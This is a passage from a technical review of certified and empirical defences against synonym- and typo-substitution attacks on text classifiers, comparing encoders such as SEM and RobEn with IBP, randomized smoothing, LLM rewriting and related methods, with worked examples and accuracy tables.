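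The test is harsh in one respect, because an arbitrary word distorts a sentence more than a near-synonym does. But the task in AG's News is only to classify an article as world events, sport, business or science and technology. An article about a football match usually contains many words that indicate its topic, and most of them remain if one word in ten changes. A short review may contain only one word that shows the writer's opinion. In entailment, if "warm" and "hot" have the same representative, "the soup was warm" and "the soup was hot" become identical, and a classifier can't tell that the second doesn't follow from the first.

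Random replacement also differs from an encoder because it replaces a word in some articles but not others, and the CNN was trained on unaltered text. An encoder removes the same distinctions from every training and test text, so the classifier can't learn the difference between "good" and "mediocre" if they share a representative.

Testing a classifier with few synonym replacements may also not show how it performs with more. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) tested classifiers that sort medical papers by type and study design. They were not very sensitive to synonym replacement at a rate of 30%, but performance fell further at 50% and 100%, most steeply for the model without robustness training. Replacing medical concepts reduced performance more than replacing synonyms did.

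SEM's standard accuracy is better evidence than the random test because it comes from classifiers that trained and predicted on encoded text. On IMDB, these classifiers could still easily tell positive reviews from negative ones. But IMDB reviews are long and strongly worded, and the SEM paper reports no results on entailment, where RobEn's losses were largest.

### Clusters that depend on the task

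The theory suggests merging words only where this doesn't mix different labels, so which merges are harmless depends on the task. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a classifier that decides whether a number is even can treat 2 and 6 as the same, but one that finds the remainder after division by 3 can't. Similarly, a topic classifier could put all four words of the running example in one cluster, because none of them indicates whether an article is about sport or business. But a sentiment classifier should keep "good" and "fair" apart.

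A developer could use the training data to estimate how much accuracy a merge would lose, for instance by comparing how often reviews with each word are positive. In the one-word example, this method would merge "great" with "good" and "fair" with "mediocre" without losing accuracy, and would make no other merges. The estimate is less reliable in longer texts. "Not" may occur about equally often in positive and negative reviews and still reverse the meaning of the next word, and rare words may appear in too few reviews to compare.

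Such clusters also fail to cover the swaps most useful to an attacker, those between words that point to different labels. The developer would have to check the reachable encodings of each text to find out how much harm these swaps do. Each task would also need its own encoder, whereas RobEn uses one encoder for all six tasks, which Jones and colleagues count as an advantage.

### Encoders that use context

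A context-sensitive encoder could give the same word different representatives in different sentences. This might help with a word like "on". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* lists "concerning", "during" and "onto" among the neighbours that counter-fitted vectors give for "on", and each fits a different use of the word. But a word can fit the sentence and still change its meaning. When BERT predicted the word from the rest of the sentence, its candidates included "after" and "over".

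*Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) introduces CONCAT, which looks for substitutes that fit the context and preserve the sentence's meaning. CONCAT's substitutes hurt a text classifier's performance less than a competing method's did. This suggests that choosing representatives in context could preserve more accuracy, but CONCAT isn't designed to give two variants of a sentence the same output.

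The main difficulty with an encoder that uses context is that an attacker can change a word's representative by swapping the words around it. The reachable encodings are then no longer a simple combination of choices at each position, so checking them all may be impossible. Jones and colleagues make this point about typo correctors, which use context and could in principle lose less information than RobEn. They still consider stable contextual encodings possible and leave them to future work.

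A classifier could keep the guarantee by encoding the text twice. The first encoder uses large clusters that cover every swap the attacker might make in any context. The second encoder chooses each word's sense from the first encoder's output alone, then maps the original word to a smaller cluster for that sense. Swapping synonyms doesn't change the first output, so the chosen senses stay the same, and so does the final encoding as long as each swap stays within the smaller cluster. The first output would have to retain enough information to identify the senses, which is doubtful if one large cluster contains more than a third of the vocabulary. Neither SEM nor RobEn does this.

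### Merging some changes and training on the rest

A developer can also use the encoder only for changes that are easy to cover, and train the classifier to withstand the others. Wang and colleagues' unified framework does this by normalizing each training input, searching for harmful changes the normalizer doesn't cover, and training on the results. The guarantee still holds for the covered changes, and the search has far fewer variants to consider. If a program uses n functions with k equivalent versions each, normalizing them removes kⁿ variants from the search.

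One test of the framework covered malware detection, using 34,995 malicious and 19,696 harmless Windows programs. The attacker could replace a function call with an equivalent one or add calls that do nothing useful. The detector combined an encoder, which merged equivalent functions into nearly 2,000 groups, with adversarial training against the added calls. This combined detector missed 5.5% of the malware under attack and 5.0% without an attack. Under attack, a detector with adversarial training alone missed 27.9%, and an undefended one missed all of it. The combined detector also wrongly flagged 11.9% of harmless programs, compared with 10.0% for the undefended one.

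The encoder could handle swaps such as "film" for "movie", leaving swaps such as "good" for "fair" to adversarial training. In a long review, the classifier could learn to rely on several words, so that one such swap doesn't change the label.

The training procedure would need one adjustment. Wang and colleagues start the search for harmful changes from the normalized input, which makes sense if the attacker can change an input repeatedly but fails if each word can be swapped only once. If "great" and "mediocre" represent the two clusters in the running example, "great" can only be swapped for "good", and "mediocre" only for "fair". Both swaps stay within their clusters, so the search would miss the harmful swap between "good" and "fair". A developer should instead apply the swaps to the original text, encode each result, and train on those encodings.

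## Similar word-replacement defences without the guarantee

Several other defences replace words or change how the classifier represents them, and some have higher reported accuracy under attack than SEM. None guarantees that all synonym variants of a text get the same label. That guarantee requires a fixed encoder that gives a word and its synonyms the same output whatever words surround them, and a classifier that receives only that output. Each method below fails to meet at least one of these conditions. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) call such defences empirical, meaning that experiments show they resist certain attacks but no proof rules out a stronger one.

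### Random replacement

Random substitution encoding, which Wang and Wang proposed in 2020, replaces randomly chosen words in a text with randomly chosen synonyms. The substitutions change each time, both in training and in use, so the classifier learns from many variants of each training text.

The proof fails at the step E(x′) = E(x), because even the same text can be encoded differently on two runs. A weaker guarantee, that all variants have the same chance of each label, would hold if the encoder replaced each word with a random member of its cluster, using the same probabilities for every word in the cluster. But here the probabilities depend on the original word. If the encoder keeps each word of the running example half the time, "great" never becomes "fair", while "good" does so a quarter of the time, so swapping "great" for "good" changes the odds of each label.

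Without a defence, random synonym swaps reduced an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB to 80.6%, and PWWS reduced it to 26.3%. With random substitution encoding, the figures were 83.1% and 82.2%, so PWWS did little more damage than random swaps. There may have been few harmful swaps left, or PWWS may have failed to find them, because it ranks swaps by their effect on the classifier's scores and random encoding makes those scores noisy. An attacker could average the scores over repeated queries, or resubmit a text until a random draw produces the wrong label. Wang and Wang report neither test. Averaging over many draws can also help the defender, and SAFER derives a certificate from it, but random substitution encoding predicts from a single draw.

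### Replacing rare words with common ones

Synonym attacks tend to replace words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* for PWWS attacks on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. On IMDB, even the substitutes that occurred in the training data were typically about a seventh as common there as the words they replaced.

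Their defence replaces each rare word with the most common of its GloVe neighbours and WordNet synonyms, if that one is more common than the original. In one favourable review, PWWS had changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the defence changed both back.

This rule is deterministic and ignores context, so the words it maps to the same output form a cluster, and the proof covers swaps within each cluster. However, these clusters need not match the attacker's substitution sets. Common words stay as they are, so a swap between two common synonyms changes the encoded text. Rare synonyms can also end up as different words. Suppose all four words of the running example count as rare and, from most to least common, are "great", "good", "fair" and "mediocre". Then "good" becomes "great", "fair" becomes "good" and "mediocre" becomes "fair", so the encoder removes only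 the swap between "great" and "good". In this example, SEM would put all four words in one cluster, and so would repeating the replacement until nothing changes.

Mozes and colleagues use the method mainly to detect attacks. They run the classifier on the original and the rewritten text, and flag the input if confidence in the original label drops too far. The flag therefore depends on the original wording, so two variants with the same rewriting can differ in whether they are flagged. They also leave open whether the method works against attackers who choose synonyms as common as the words they replace. In preliminary tests, this restriction made attacks much weaker because it left fewer synonyms to choose from.

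*Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) trains BERT both to classify a text and to detect whether it has been attacked. The defence changes only the texts that BERT flags as attacked. It replaces about 30% of their words, including the rare ones, with random choices from their more common synonyms.

The proof fails here because two flagged variants can get different replacements, and because a variant the detector misses reaches the classifier unchanged. Bao and colleagues accept this to protect standard accuracy. On MR, a set of short film reviews, SAFER lowered BERT's standard accuracy from 86.2% to 79.0%, while their method raised it slightly, to 86.6%. Under TextFooler, an attack that replaces the most influential words with synonyms, accuracy was 55.4% with SAFER and 66.0% with their method. But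 they used TextFooler to generate the detector's training examples, so this result is weaker evidence about attacks that choose words differently.

### Keeping the inflection as a separate symbol

Base-Inflection Encoding deals with changes of grammatical form, such as "take" to "took" (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020, *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding*). It uses a part-of-speech tagger to find nouns, verbs and adjectives, then writes each inflected word as its base form followed by a symbol for the inflection, so "took" becomes "take" plus a past-tense symbol.

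The base form works like a representative, but the classifier also sees the extra symbol, which marks the form the writer used. Changing "take" to "took" therefore changes the encoded text. Tan and colleagues keep the symbol because it preserves grammatical information and usually lets them reconstruct the original sentence.

Dropping the symbol wouldn't fully restore the proof, because the tagger uses context. The base form of "saw" is "see" when it's a verb and "saw" when it's a noun, so changing another word in the sentence could change how "saw" is encoded. A fixed table with one base form per word would avoid this, but it would encode the tool and the verb identically.

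A consistent base form helps with unfamiliar text. Tan and colleagues compared their base-form encoding with brief extra training on texts with altered inflections. On attacked MNLI examples from the same genres as the training data, the extra training did better, with 83.9% accuracy against 81.1%. On attacked examples from other genres, the encoding did better, with 81.0% against 75.8%.

### Correcting typos

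Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a recurrent network to recognise randomly misspelled words and correct them before the text reached the classifier. Changing a single well-chosen character had reduced a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the network raised it to 75%.

The network reads words in sequence, so a typo in one word can affect its guess for another. Training also doesn't ensure that all misspellings of a word lead to the same guess. Pruthi and colleagues found that better word recognition doesn't always make the classifier more robust. The proof suggests this is because robustness depends on how many different outputs an attacker can cause, and a corrector that is usually right may still produce many different wrong ones. RobEn, by contrast, often outputs the wrong word but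 leaves the attacker few alternatives.

### Moving synonym vectors close together

The 2022 defence of Yang and colleagues changes the word vectors during training and leaves the text unchanged. For each word, it adds a penalty equal to the word's average distance from its synonyms minus its average distance from randomly chosen other words. It caps each distance to the other words, so training stops pushing them away once they reach the cap.

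"Film" and "movie" then have almost the same vector, but the classifier still receives two different inputs. A network can magnify small differences, and even a small change in the scores can change the label if two labels are nearly tied. Guaranteeing the same label would require a proven limit on how much the scores can change, which this training doesn't compute.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the vectors. Yang and colleagues took the vectors from an LSTM trained this way, kept them fixed and trained an ordinary CNN on top. This CNN scored 79.2% on IMDB under PWWS, compared with 0.9% for a CNN with fixed GloVe vectors.

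Synonym chains are a problem for this method too. When Yang and colleagues stopped pushing other words away, standard accuracy was lower than at any other setting. They explain that words with several meanings pull all their synonyms together, much as a chain of swaps joins unrelated words in a connected component.

Applying the method to BERT required adding whole words to the vocabulary, because the method needs one vector per word and BERT splits many words into pieces. Accuracy under PWWS was 64.7% with the dataset's 30,000 most frequent words in the vocabulary and 81.2% with the 50,000 most frequent.

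### Rewriting the input with a language model

A language model, unlike a fixed table, can use the whole sentence to decide what an odd word probably means. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, an early test of this approach, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite news texts that TextFooler had altered. When the prompt included the correct label, which a real defender doesn't know, BERT classified 81.3% of the rewritten texts correctly, up from 19.4% without rewriting. With a plain request for a paraphrase, accuracy was 52.7%.

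*Reformulation is All You Need* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to paraphrase each text, summarize it, and translate it into another language and back, without giving GPT-4o the label. The classifier labelled all three versions, and the majority label became the final answer. On AG's News, this raised RoBERTa's accuracy on texts altered by PWWS from 12.3% to 82.0%. Against DeepWordBug, which alters characters within words, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 89.5%.

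The invariance proof would apply if the model rewrote every variant of a text into exactly the same words, but nothing in these methods ensures this. Turning off random sampling makes the model give the same output whenever it gets the same input, but different variants can still produce different outputs. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more self-consistent language models, reports that leading models frequently fail to give the same output when a prompt is paraphrased. The requirement is especially strict for rewriting, because one different word in the output breaks the proof. There are also too many variants for a defender to check them all.

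Other recent designs more clearly fail to meet the condition. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a defence that randomly corrupts the input before a language model reconstructs it. The reconstruction is likely to keep common phrases and lose strange attack strings, but it isn't guaranteed to restore the original wording. *ContiGuard* (2026), a system for detecting disguised toxic language, adds a language model's guess at the original meaning to the altered text. The classifier receives both, so its input still includes the attacker's wording.

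A model that uses context to repair text can also change the writer's meaning. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reasoning model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, to find and undo suspicious changes. This reduced the attack's average success rate across three GLUE tasks from 37.3% to 24.2%. In one mostly positive film review, the model identified "hate" as an attacker's change and replaced it with "love". The paper lists this as a successful repair, but the same edit to a review that nobody had tampered with would reverse the writer's opinion. A synonym encoder can also blur an opinion, but its table shows in advance which words it will merge.

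The evidence for rewriting also comes mostly from weak attacks. Jiang and colleagues altered the texts to fool the undefended classifier, then rewrote them. An attacker with access to the whole system could instead search for swaps that still cause errors after rewriting. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, surveyed related defences that hide or disturb parts of a text and have a model restore them. They found that nobody had tested one with an attack that uses gradients computed through the restoring step.

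### What giving up the guarantee gains

The table gives one result for each method with a reported effect on standard accuracy. Accuracies are in percent and changes in points.

| Source | Classifier and data | Attack | Change in standard accuracy | Under attack, no defence | Under attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | LSTM, IMDB | PWWS | −1.8 | 26.3 | 82.2 |
| Mozes and colleagues | RoBERTa, IMDB | PWWS | −0.2 | 41.0 | 75.4 |
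| Bao and colleagues | BERT, IMDB | TextFooler | +0.4 | 12.4 | 89.2 |
| Tan and colleagues | BERT, MNLI | Changed inflections | −0.4 | 58.7 | 76.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | BERT, IMDB | PWWS | −1.1 | 16.6 | 81.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues | RoBERTa, AG's News | PWWS | +0.4 | 12.3 | 82.0 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the attacks and synonym lists differ. Mozes and colleagues, like Jiang and colleagues, also tested on texts altered to fool the undefended classifier. SEM did clearly better on such texts than when it was attacked directly.

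These methods lower standard accuracy only a little, and so does SEM. Yang and colleagues compared their method with SEM directly, using BERT. Their method's standard accuracy was 1.4 points higher on IMDB and slightly lower on Yelp-5 and Yahoo! Answers. The advantage over RobEn is larger, because RobEn's clusters for typos lower accuracy far more.

Flexibility is a clearer gain. A language model can infer a word's meaning from its context, needs no synonym list, and can handle typos and synonyms with the same prompt. But it needs much more computation than a table lookup. To reduce this, Jiang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models to imitate GPT-4o's rewriting. With these models, accuracy under PWWS was 76.5%, and standard accuracy was 2.9 points lower than without a defence.

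A developer can keep part of the guarantee by running a synonym encoder before the language model that rewrites the text. The language model then receives the same input for all in-cluster variants, so it returns the same output if it doesn't use random sampling. If the language model runs first, it may turn two variants into different sentences that the encoder can't reliably merge. But running the encoder first removes distinctions that the language model can't recover, which loses some of the context that made rewriting attractive.

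## Comparison with certificates from bounds and random sampling

A synonym encoder protects against a swap by treating the two words as one. Two other kinds of defence keep all words separate and try to prove, for each text, that no allowed combination of swaps changes the label. Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates limits on the classifier's output across those swaps. Randomized smoothing runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the text and takes the most common label.

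### Drawing a box around the synonyms

For each position in a text, Jia and colleagues take the vectors of all words in the substitution set and draw the smallest box around them, with sides parallel to the axes. If φ(w)ⱼ is coordinate j of the vector for word w, and S is the substitution set, the box extends in that coordinate from

ℓⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ to uⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S.

IBP then uses the limits on each layer's inputs to compute limits on its outputs. A weighted sum is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and those with negative weights are at their lower limits. If a function never decreases, its output limits are its values at the input limits. One such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. IBP certifies the text if the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case the final limits allow.

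Suppose a review consists of the word "good", which an attacker may replace with "great" or "fair". A toy network subtracts the second coordinate of the word's vector from the first, applies ReLU, and then subtracts 0.5. It labels the review positive if the output is above zero.

| Word | Vector | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | (5, 4) | 1 | 0.5 |
| good | (3, 1) | 2 | 1.5 |
| fair | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.5 |

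All three words get the positive label, so the review is safe. But the box runs from 2 to 5 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 4 in the second. The difference therefore ranges from 2 − 4 = −2 to 5 − 0 = 5. ReLU changes these limits to 0 and 5, and the output lies between −0.5 and 4.5. The lower limit is negative, so IBP can't certify the review. The worst corner of the box, (2, 4), combines the first coordinate of "fair" with the second of "great", and no word has that vector.

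Such errors grow from layer to layer. An ordinary CNN scored 7.9% under the genetic attack on IMDB, but IBP could certify only 0.1% of the reviews. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the limits tight. They minimize

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper limit on the worst-case loss,

where the loss measures the classifier's error and κ sets the weight of the second term. The boxes start as points and grow to full size during training. When Jia and colleagues used full-sized boxes from the start, the CNN's certified accuracy was five points lower. They also train an extra layer that rearranges the word vectors before they draw the boxes. Without it, no CNN reached more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

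Even with this training, the LSTM reached only 63.0% certified accuracy on IMDB, compared with 74.2% for the CNN. Jia and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's long chain of calculations amplifies the errors. The training also makes it harder to fit the data. The certified CNN classified 86% of its training reviews correctly, while an ordinary CNN classified 89% of test reviews it had not seen correctly.

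### How an encoder shrinks the box

Suppose an encoder uses the clusters {great, good} and {fair, mediocre}, with "good" and "fair" as representatives. If the review says "great", the attacker may replace it with "good". Without the encoder, the box around these two words gives a difference between −1 and 4, and IBP fails again. With the encoder, both words become "good" and the box shrinks to the point (3, 1). The lower and upper limits are then equal at every layer, so IBP gives the exact output, here 1.5, for a network of any depth.

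If the review says "good", the attacker can still change it to "fair", which has a different representative. The box now has to contain only the vectors of "good" and "fair". The difference is between 1 and 3 and the output is between 0.5 and 2.5, so IBP certifies a review that it couldn't certify before.

The box doesn't always shrink for swaps between clusters. In the running example, where the four words lie on a line, the substitution set of "good" extends from "great" at 0 to "fair" at 0.8. If "great" and "mediocre" are the representatives, an attacker who replaces "good" with "fair" changes the classifier's input from "great" to "mediocre", so the box extends from 0 to 1.2. If a developer instead trains the classifier from scratch and gives each cluster the average vector of its members, the box extends from 0.2 to 1.0, which is as long as the original.

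### Voting on random copies

SAFER, the randomized smoothing method of Ye and colleagues, needs no knowledge of the classifier's internals. It gives each word a perturbation set, a list of related words that is usually larger than the attacker's substitution set. To classify a text, SAFER makes many copies, replaces each word in each copy with a random member of that word's perturbation set, and returns the label that the classifier gives to the most copies.

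This vote is stable because synonyms have similar perturbation sets. If "good" and "great" share 98% of theirs, replacing one with the other has little effect on which copies SAFER produces. Let qᵢ be the smallest overlap between the perturbation set of word i and that of any word the attacker may put in its place. If the attacker changes R words, the share of copies with any given label changes by at most

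Q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R.

The correct label's share of the copies may fall by as much as Q, and the runner-up's may rise by as much as Q. SAFER therefore certifies a text if the correct label leads by more than 2Q. When 90% of the copies get the correct label and 10% get the other one, the lead is 0.8. With ten replaceable words and overlaps of 98%, Q is 0.18, so SAFER certifies the text. With 100 replaceable words, even overlaps of 99% give a Q of 0.63. The lead would then have to exceed 1.27, but it can't be more than 1.

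In long reviews, then, most words must have exactly the same perturbation set as their synonyms. In SAFER, this happens when a chain-connected group has fewer than 100 words, because each word's perturbation set is then the whole group. If this holds for all replaceable words in a text, Q is zero and any lead is enough. The random copies of every variant then have the same distribution, much as an encoder gives every variant the same encoding.

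SAFER can't classify every possible copy, so Ye and colleagues use 5,000 random ones and accept a 1% risk of certifying a text that doesn't meet the condition. With two labels, the measured lead must exceed 2Q by about 0.046 to allow for sampling error. Certificates from IBP and encoders don't have this 1% risk.

The size limit K on the perturbation sets involves the same compromise as the size of synonym clusters. Ye and colleagues measured it for a CNN on IMDB, in percent:

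| K | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

Larger sets overlap more, so the gap between the two accuracies narrows from 23 points to 2. But they also replace words with less closely related ones, until the classifier can no longer recognise the sentiment.

At K = 100, SAFER's certified accuracy was slightly higher than the 79.74% that Ye and colleagues measured for IBP. With BERT, SAFER reached 87.35%. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, certified accuracy was only 24.92% for SAFER and 14.00% for IBP.

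### Differences between the three guarantees

| | Encoder | IBP | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | Every text keeps its label under in-cluster swaps | A particular text keeps the correct label under all allowed swaps | The same as IBP, with a stated confidence |
| Overlapping substitution sets | Merges the whole chain or leaves some swaps uncovered | Handles them without merging words | Handles them without merging words |
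| Classifiers | Any that always gives the same answer to the same input | Networks whose layers have usable bounds | Any |
| Training | Almost no extra time | Two to four times as long per epoch | Uses randomly altered texts |
| Use | A table lookup | One calculation of bounds per text | Thousands of classifier runs per certificate |
| Limit on the number of swaps | Unnecessary within clusters | None in the version by Jia and colleagues | Can make the certificate easier to obtain |

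IBP and SAFER need the correct label to measure certified accuracy, but a developer can also use them on unlabelled texts to check whether the predicted label wins under every allowed swap. If it does, the prediction has the same kind of invariance that an encoder provides. The encoder's guarantee applies to every future text without a further check, whereas IBP and SAFER must be run on each text and may fail to certify it.

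The main advantage of certificates from bounds and random sampling is that they can cover all three swaps in the running example without treating "great" and "mediocre" as the same word, which a single cluster would do.

IBP is fast once training is complete. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 IMDB reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews. But Wang and colleagues left IBP out of their BERT experiments because the bounds available at the time were too loose for large pretrained models. Ye and colleagues add that IBP for word swaps needs one vector per word, which rules out classifiers that split words into pieces.

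If the attacker may change only a few words, SAFER multiplies only that many of the lowest overlaps. For a review with 100 replaceable words, each with an overlap of 99%, a limit of four swaps reduces Q from 0.63 to 0.04.

### SEM against IBP

SEM's published accuracies are upper limits on robust accuracy, while IBP's certified accuracies are lower limits, so a higher figure for SEM doesn't mean it is more robust. On IMDB, an LSTM with SEM scored 72.2% under greedy search. Jia and colleagues' IBP-trained LSTM had a certified accuracy of 63.0% and scored 64.7% under the genetic attack, so its robust accuracy on its test reviews is between those two figures. SEM's could be anywhere up to 72.2%, so either model may be more robust.

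For the two CNNs, SEM's upper limit of 66.4% is below IBP's lower limit of 74.2%. This gap would be conclusive if both limits came from the same texts and substitution sets, but the two groups used different networks, test reviews and rules for choosing synonyms.

Wang and colleagues avoided some of these differences by training their own IBP models and running the same attacks on them as on the SEM models. On IMDB, the CNN had a standard accuracy of 78.6% with IBP and 86.8% with SEM. Under greedy search, IBP was more accurate, at 72.5% compared with 66.4% for SEM. The next table gives standard accuracy and the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks, in percent.

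| Dataset | Classifier | Standard, IBP | Standard, SEM | Under attack, IBP | Under attack, SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 78.6 | 86.8 | 71.5 | 66.4 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 79.5 | 86.8 | 69.0 | 72.2 |
| IMDB | Bi-LSTM | 78.2 | 87.6 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| AG's News | CNN | 89.4 | 89.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| AG's News | LSTM | 86.3 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 85.0 |
| AG's News | Bi-LSTM | 89.1 | 91.4 | 75.5 | 87.0 |
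| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 64.2 | 65.8 | 61.0 | 49.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 51.2 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 48.6 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Bi-LSTM | 59.0 | 70.2 | 38.5 | 53.4 |

SEM had higher standard accuracy than IBP in all nine cases. Under attack, IBP did better with every CNN, and SEM usually did better with the recurrent networks. This fits Jia and colleagues' finding that IBP works less well on LSTMs.

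The accuracy figures under attack may also be calculated differently, because several of SEM's seem to be scaled by standard accuracy, while IBP's seem to be simple percentages of the 200 sampled texts.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports a later comparison on 1,000 texts per dataset, with the same SEM figures that Yang and colleagues published in 2022. On IMDB, IBP scored 75.9% under PWWS with a CNN and 67.5% with a Bi-LSTM, while SEM scored 62.2% and 61.9%. On Yahoo! Answers, IBP was one point ahead of SEM with the CNN and almost ten points behind with the Bi-LSTM.

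RobEn is easier to compare with certified training because its exact check gives a true robust accuracy. A certified model would be provably more robust on SST-2 if its certified accuracy under the same typo rules were above the 80.7% of BERT with agglomerative clusters. Jia and colleagues write that IBP could handle typos in principle, but each word would have more variants than in their synonym experiments. Extra variants affect RobEn only if they produce new encodings.

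### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud limit how quickly a network's outputs can change. Their growth bound matrix contains a number Mᵢⱼ for each output i and input coordinate j, which is at least as large as the rate at which that coordinate can change that output anywhere in the input space. If a swap changes coordinate j by δⱼ, output i changes by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · |δⱼ|.

For example, if the entries are 0.2 and 0.1 and the changes are 1 and 2, the output can change by at most 0.4. A text is provably safe if the correct label's lead over each other label is larger than the sum of the maximum changes in their two scores that the bounds allow.

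During training, Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the matrix's entries to the loss to make the network's output less sensitive to changes in its input. They derive the matrix for CNNs, LSTMs and S4, a newer network that also processes words in order. One epoch of Bi-LSTM training on IMDB took 25 seconds with their method and almost five minutes with IBP.

They report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, but this is the Bi-LSTM's accuracy under the PSO attack. The same model scored 76.8% under PWWS and 77.8% under the genetic algorithm. Certified accuracy would require comparing each text's lead with its bound, whereas their robustness results are all accuracies under attack. The results are still good. The CNN had a standard accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 81.7% for IBP, and scored 76.3% under PWWS, slightly more than IBP's 75.9%. With BERT, the method scored 90.6% under TextFooler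 on 500 reviews. S4 benefited less, scoring 49.4% under PWWS and 42.6% under PSO.

In 2026, *S-GBT* added limits on the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the rates of change themselves vary. If Tᵢⱼₖ is the limit for output i and coordinates j and k, the allowed change in output i becomes

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ · |δⱼ| · |δₖ|.

The formula can only give a looser certificate than its first sum alone, although the paper describes it as tighter. The entries of M already limit the rates of change everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound on its own, and the second sum makes it larger. A second-order bound could be tighter if it used the actual rates of change at the text in question. Any benefit of S-GBT must therefore come from its effect on training. For LSTMs, the training penalty covers only the last step in each reading direction, so it doesn't directly limit the effect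 of a swap near the middle of a text.

The headline result of 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers is again accuracy under PSO, measured only on texts that the CNN classified correctly before the attack. The CNN's standard accuracy was 63.3%, so about 57% of all texts kept the correct label under attack. The earlier method scored 67.3% under PSO, with a standard accuracy of 72.8%. Bouri and Saoud describe their test texts as a random sample and don't mention restricting it to texts classified correctly before the attack. If 67.3% is a share of all texts, S-GBT did worse under PSO than the method it extends.

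### CluCERT and its clusters of sentences

Despite its name, CluCERT doesn't use clusters of synonyms. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, a different group from the developers of SEM, apply randomized smoothing to large language models in four steps:

1. A language model picks out the most important words of the input and drops the rest.
2. The method makes 1,000 copies and replaces randomly chosen words in each with similar ones, mainly from WordNet.
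3. It converts each copy into a vector, groups the copies by similarity and keeps only the largest group.
4. The language model classifies the remaining copies, and the most common label wins.

Step 3 clusters whole altered sentences to remove copies whose meaning has changed. The method builds new clusters for each input and doesn't map two variants of a text to the same form, so this isn't canonicalization.

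The certificate covers a number of changed words, whatever the attacker replaces them with. Suppose a text has n words, each copy keeps s of them, and the attacker changes d words. The chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. CluCERT certifies d changes if the winning label leads every other label by more than 2γΔ. The factor γ describes how likely the prediction is to change when a copy does keep a changed word. The proof always allows γ = 1, but CluCERT replaces γ with the winning label's share of the votes, which requires an assumption of approximate independence.

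This can increase the certified number of changes. For a text of 20 words, with two words kept per copy and a vote of 70% to 30%, the certificate covers two changes when γ = 1 and three when γ = 0.7.

Three other steps weaken the guarantee. The proof assumes that two copies are identical if they keep the same unchanged words, but a WordNet replacement depends on the word it replaces, which the attacker may have changed. The filter in step 3 depends on the whole set of copies, so it may remove different copies for an altered text than for the original. The certificate applies to the shortened text, but changing a word in the full text could affect which words the language model keeps.

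With GPT-3.5, CluCERT certified an average of 1.58 changed words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG's News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. RanMASK, an earlier method that hides random words, certified 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. Without the sentence clusters, CluCERT still certified 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05, so most of the improvement came from its other parts.

A synonym encoder could fix the problem with the WordNet lookup. If the lookup used the word's cluster instead of the word itself, swapping a word for another in its cluster would not change the replacement.

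### AdaptDel and edit distance

Encoders, IBP and SAFER all assume the attacker leaves the number of words unchanged. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies a classifier against a limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements, and the replacements need not be synonyms. It makes many shortened copies of the text by deleting each word or word piece with the same probability, then classifies the copies and takes a vote.

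Suppose the classifier labels 99% of the shortened copies correctly, and each word has a 90% chance of deletion. If an attacker replaces r words, the original and altered texts produce the same copy whenever the method deletes all r of them, which happens with probability 0.9^r. The share of copies labeled correctly can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9^r. With two labels, the correct one keeps its majority for up to six replacements, so the certificate covers that many.

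A higher deletion rate lets the certificate cover more changes but leaves the classifier fewer words. Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and remain recognisable, so AdaptDel raises the rate with length. With a minimum rate of 90% and an average text length of 200 words in the dataset, an 800-word text would have a rate of 97.5%, leaving about 20 words in each copy. If the classifier still labelled 99% of these copies correctly, the certificate would cover 26 replacements.

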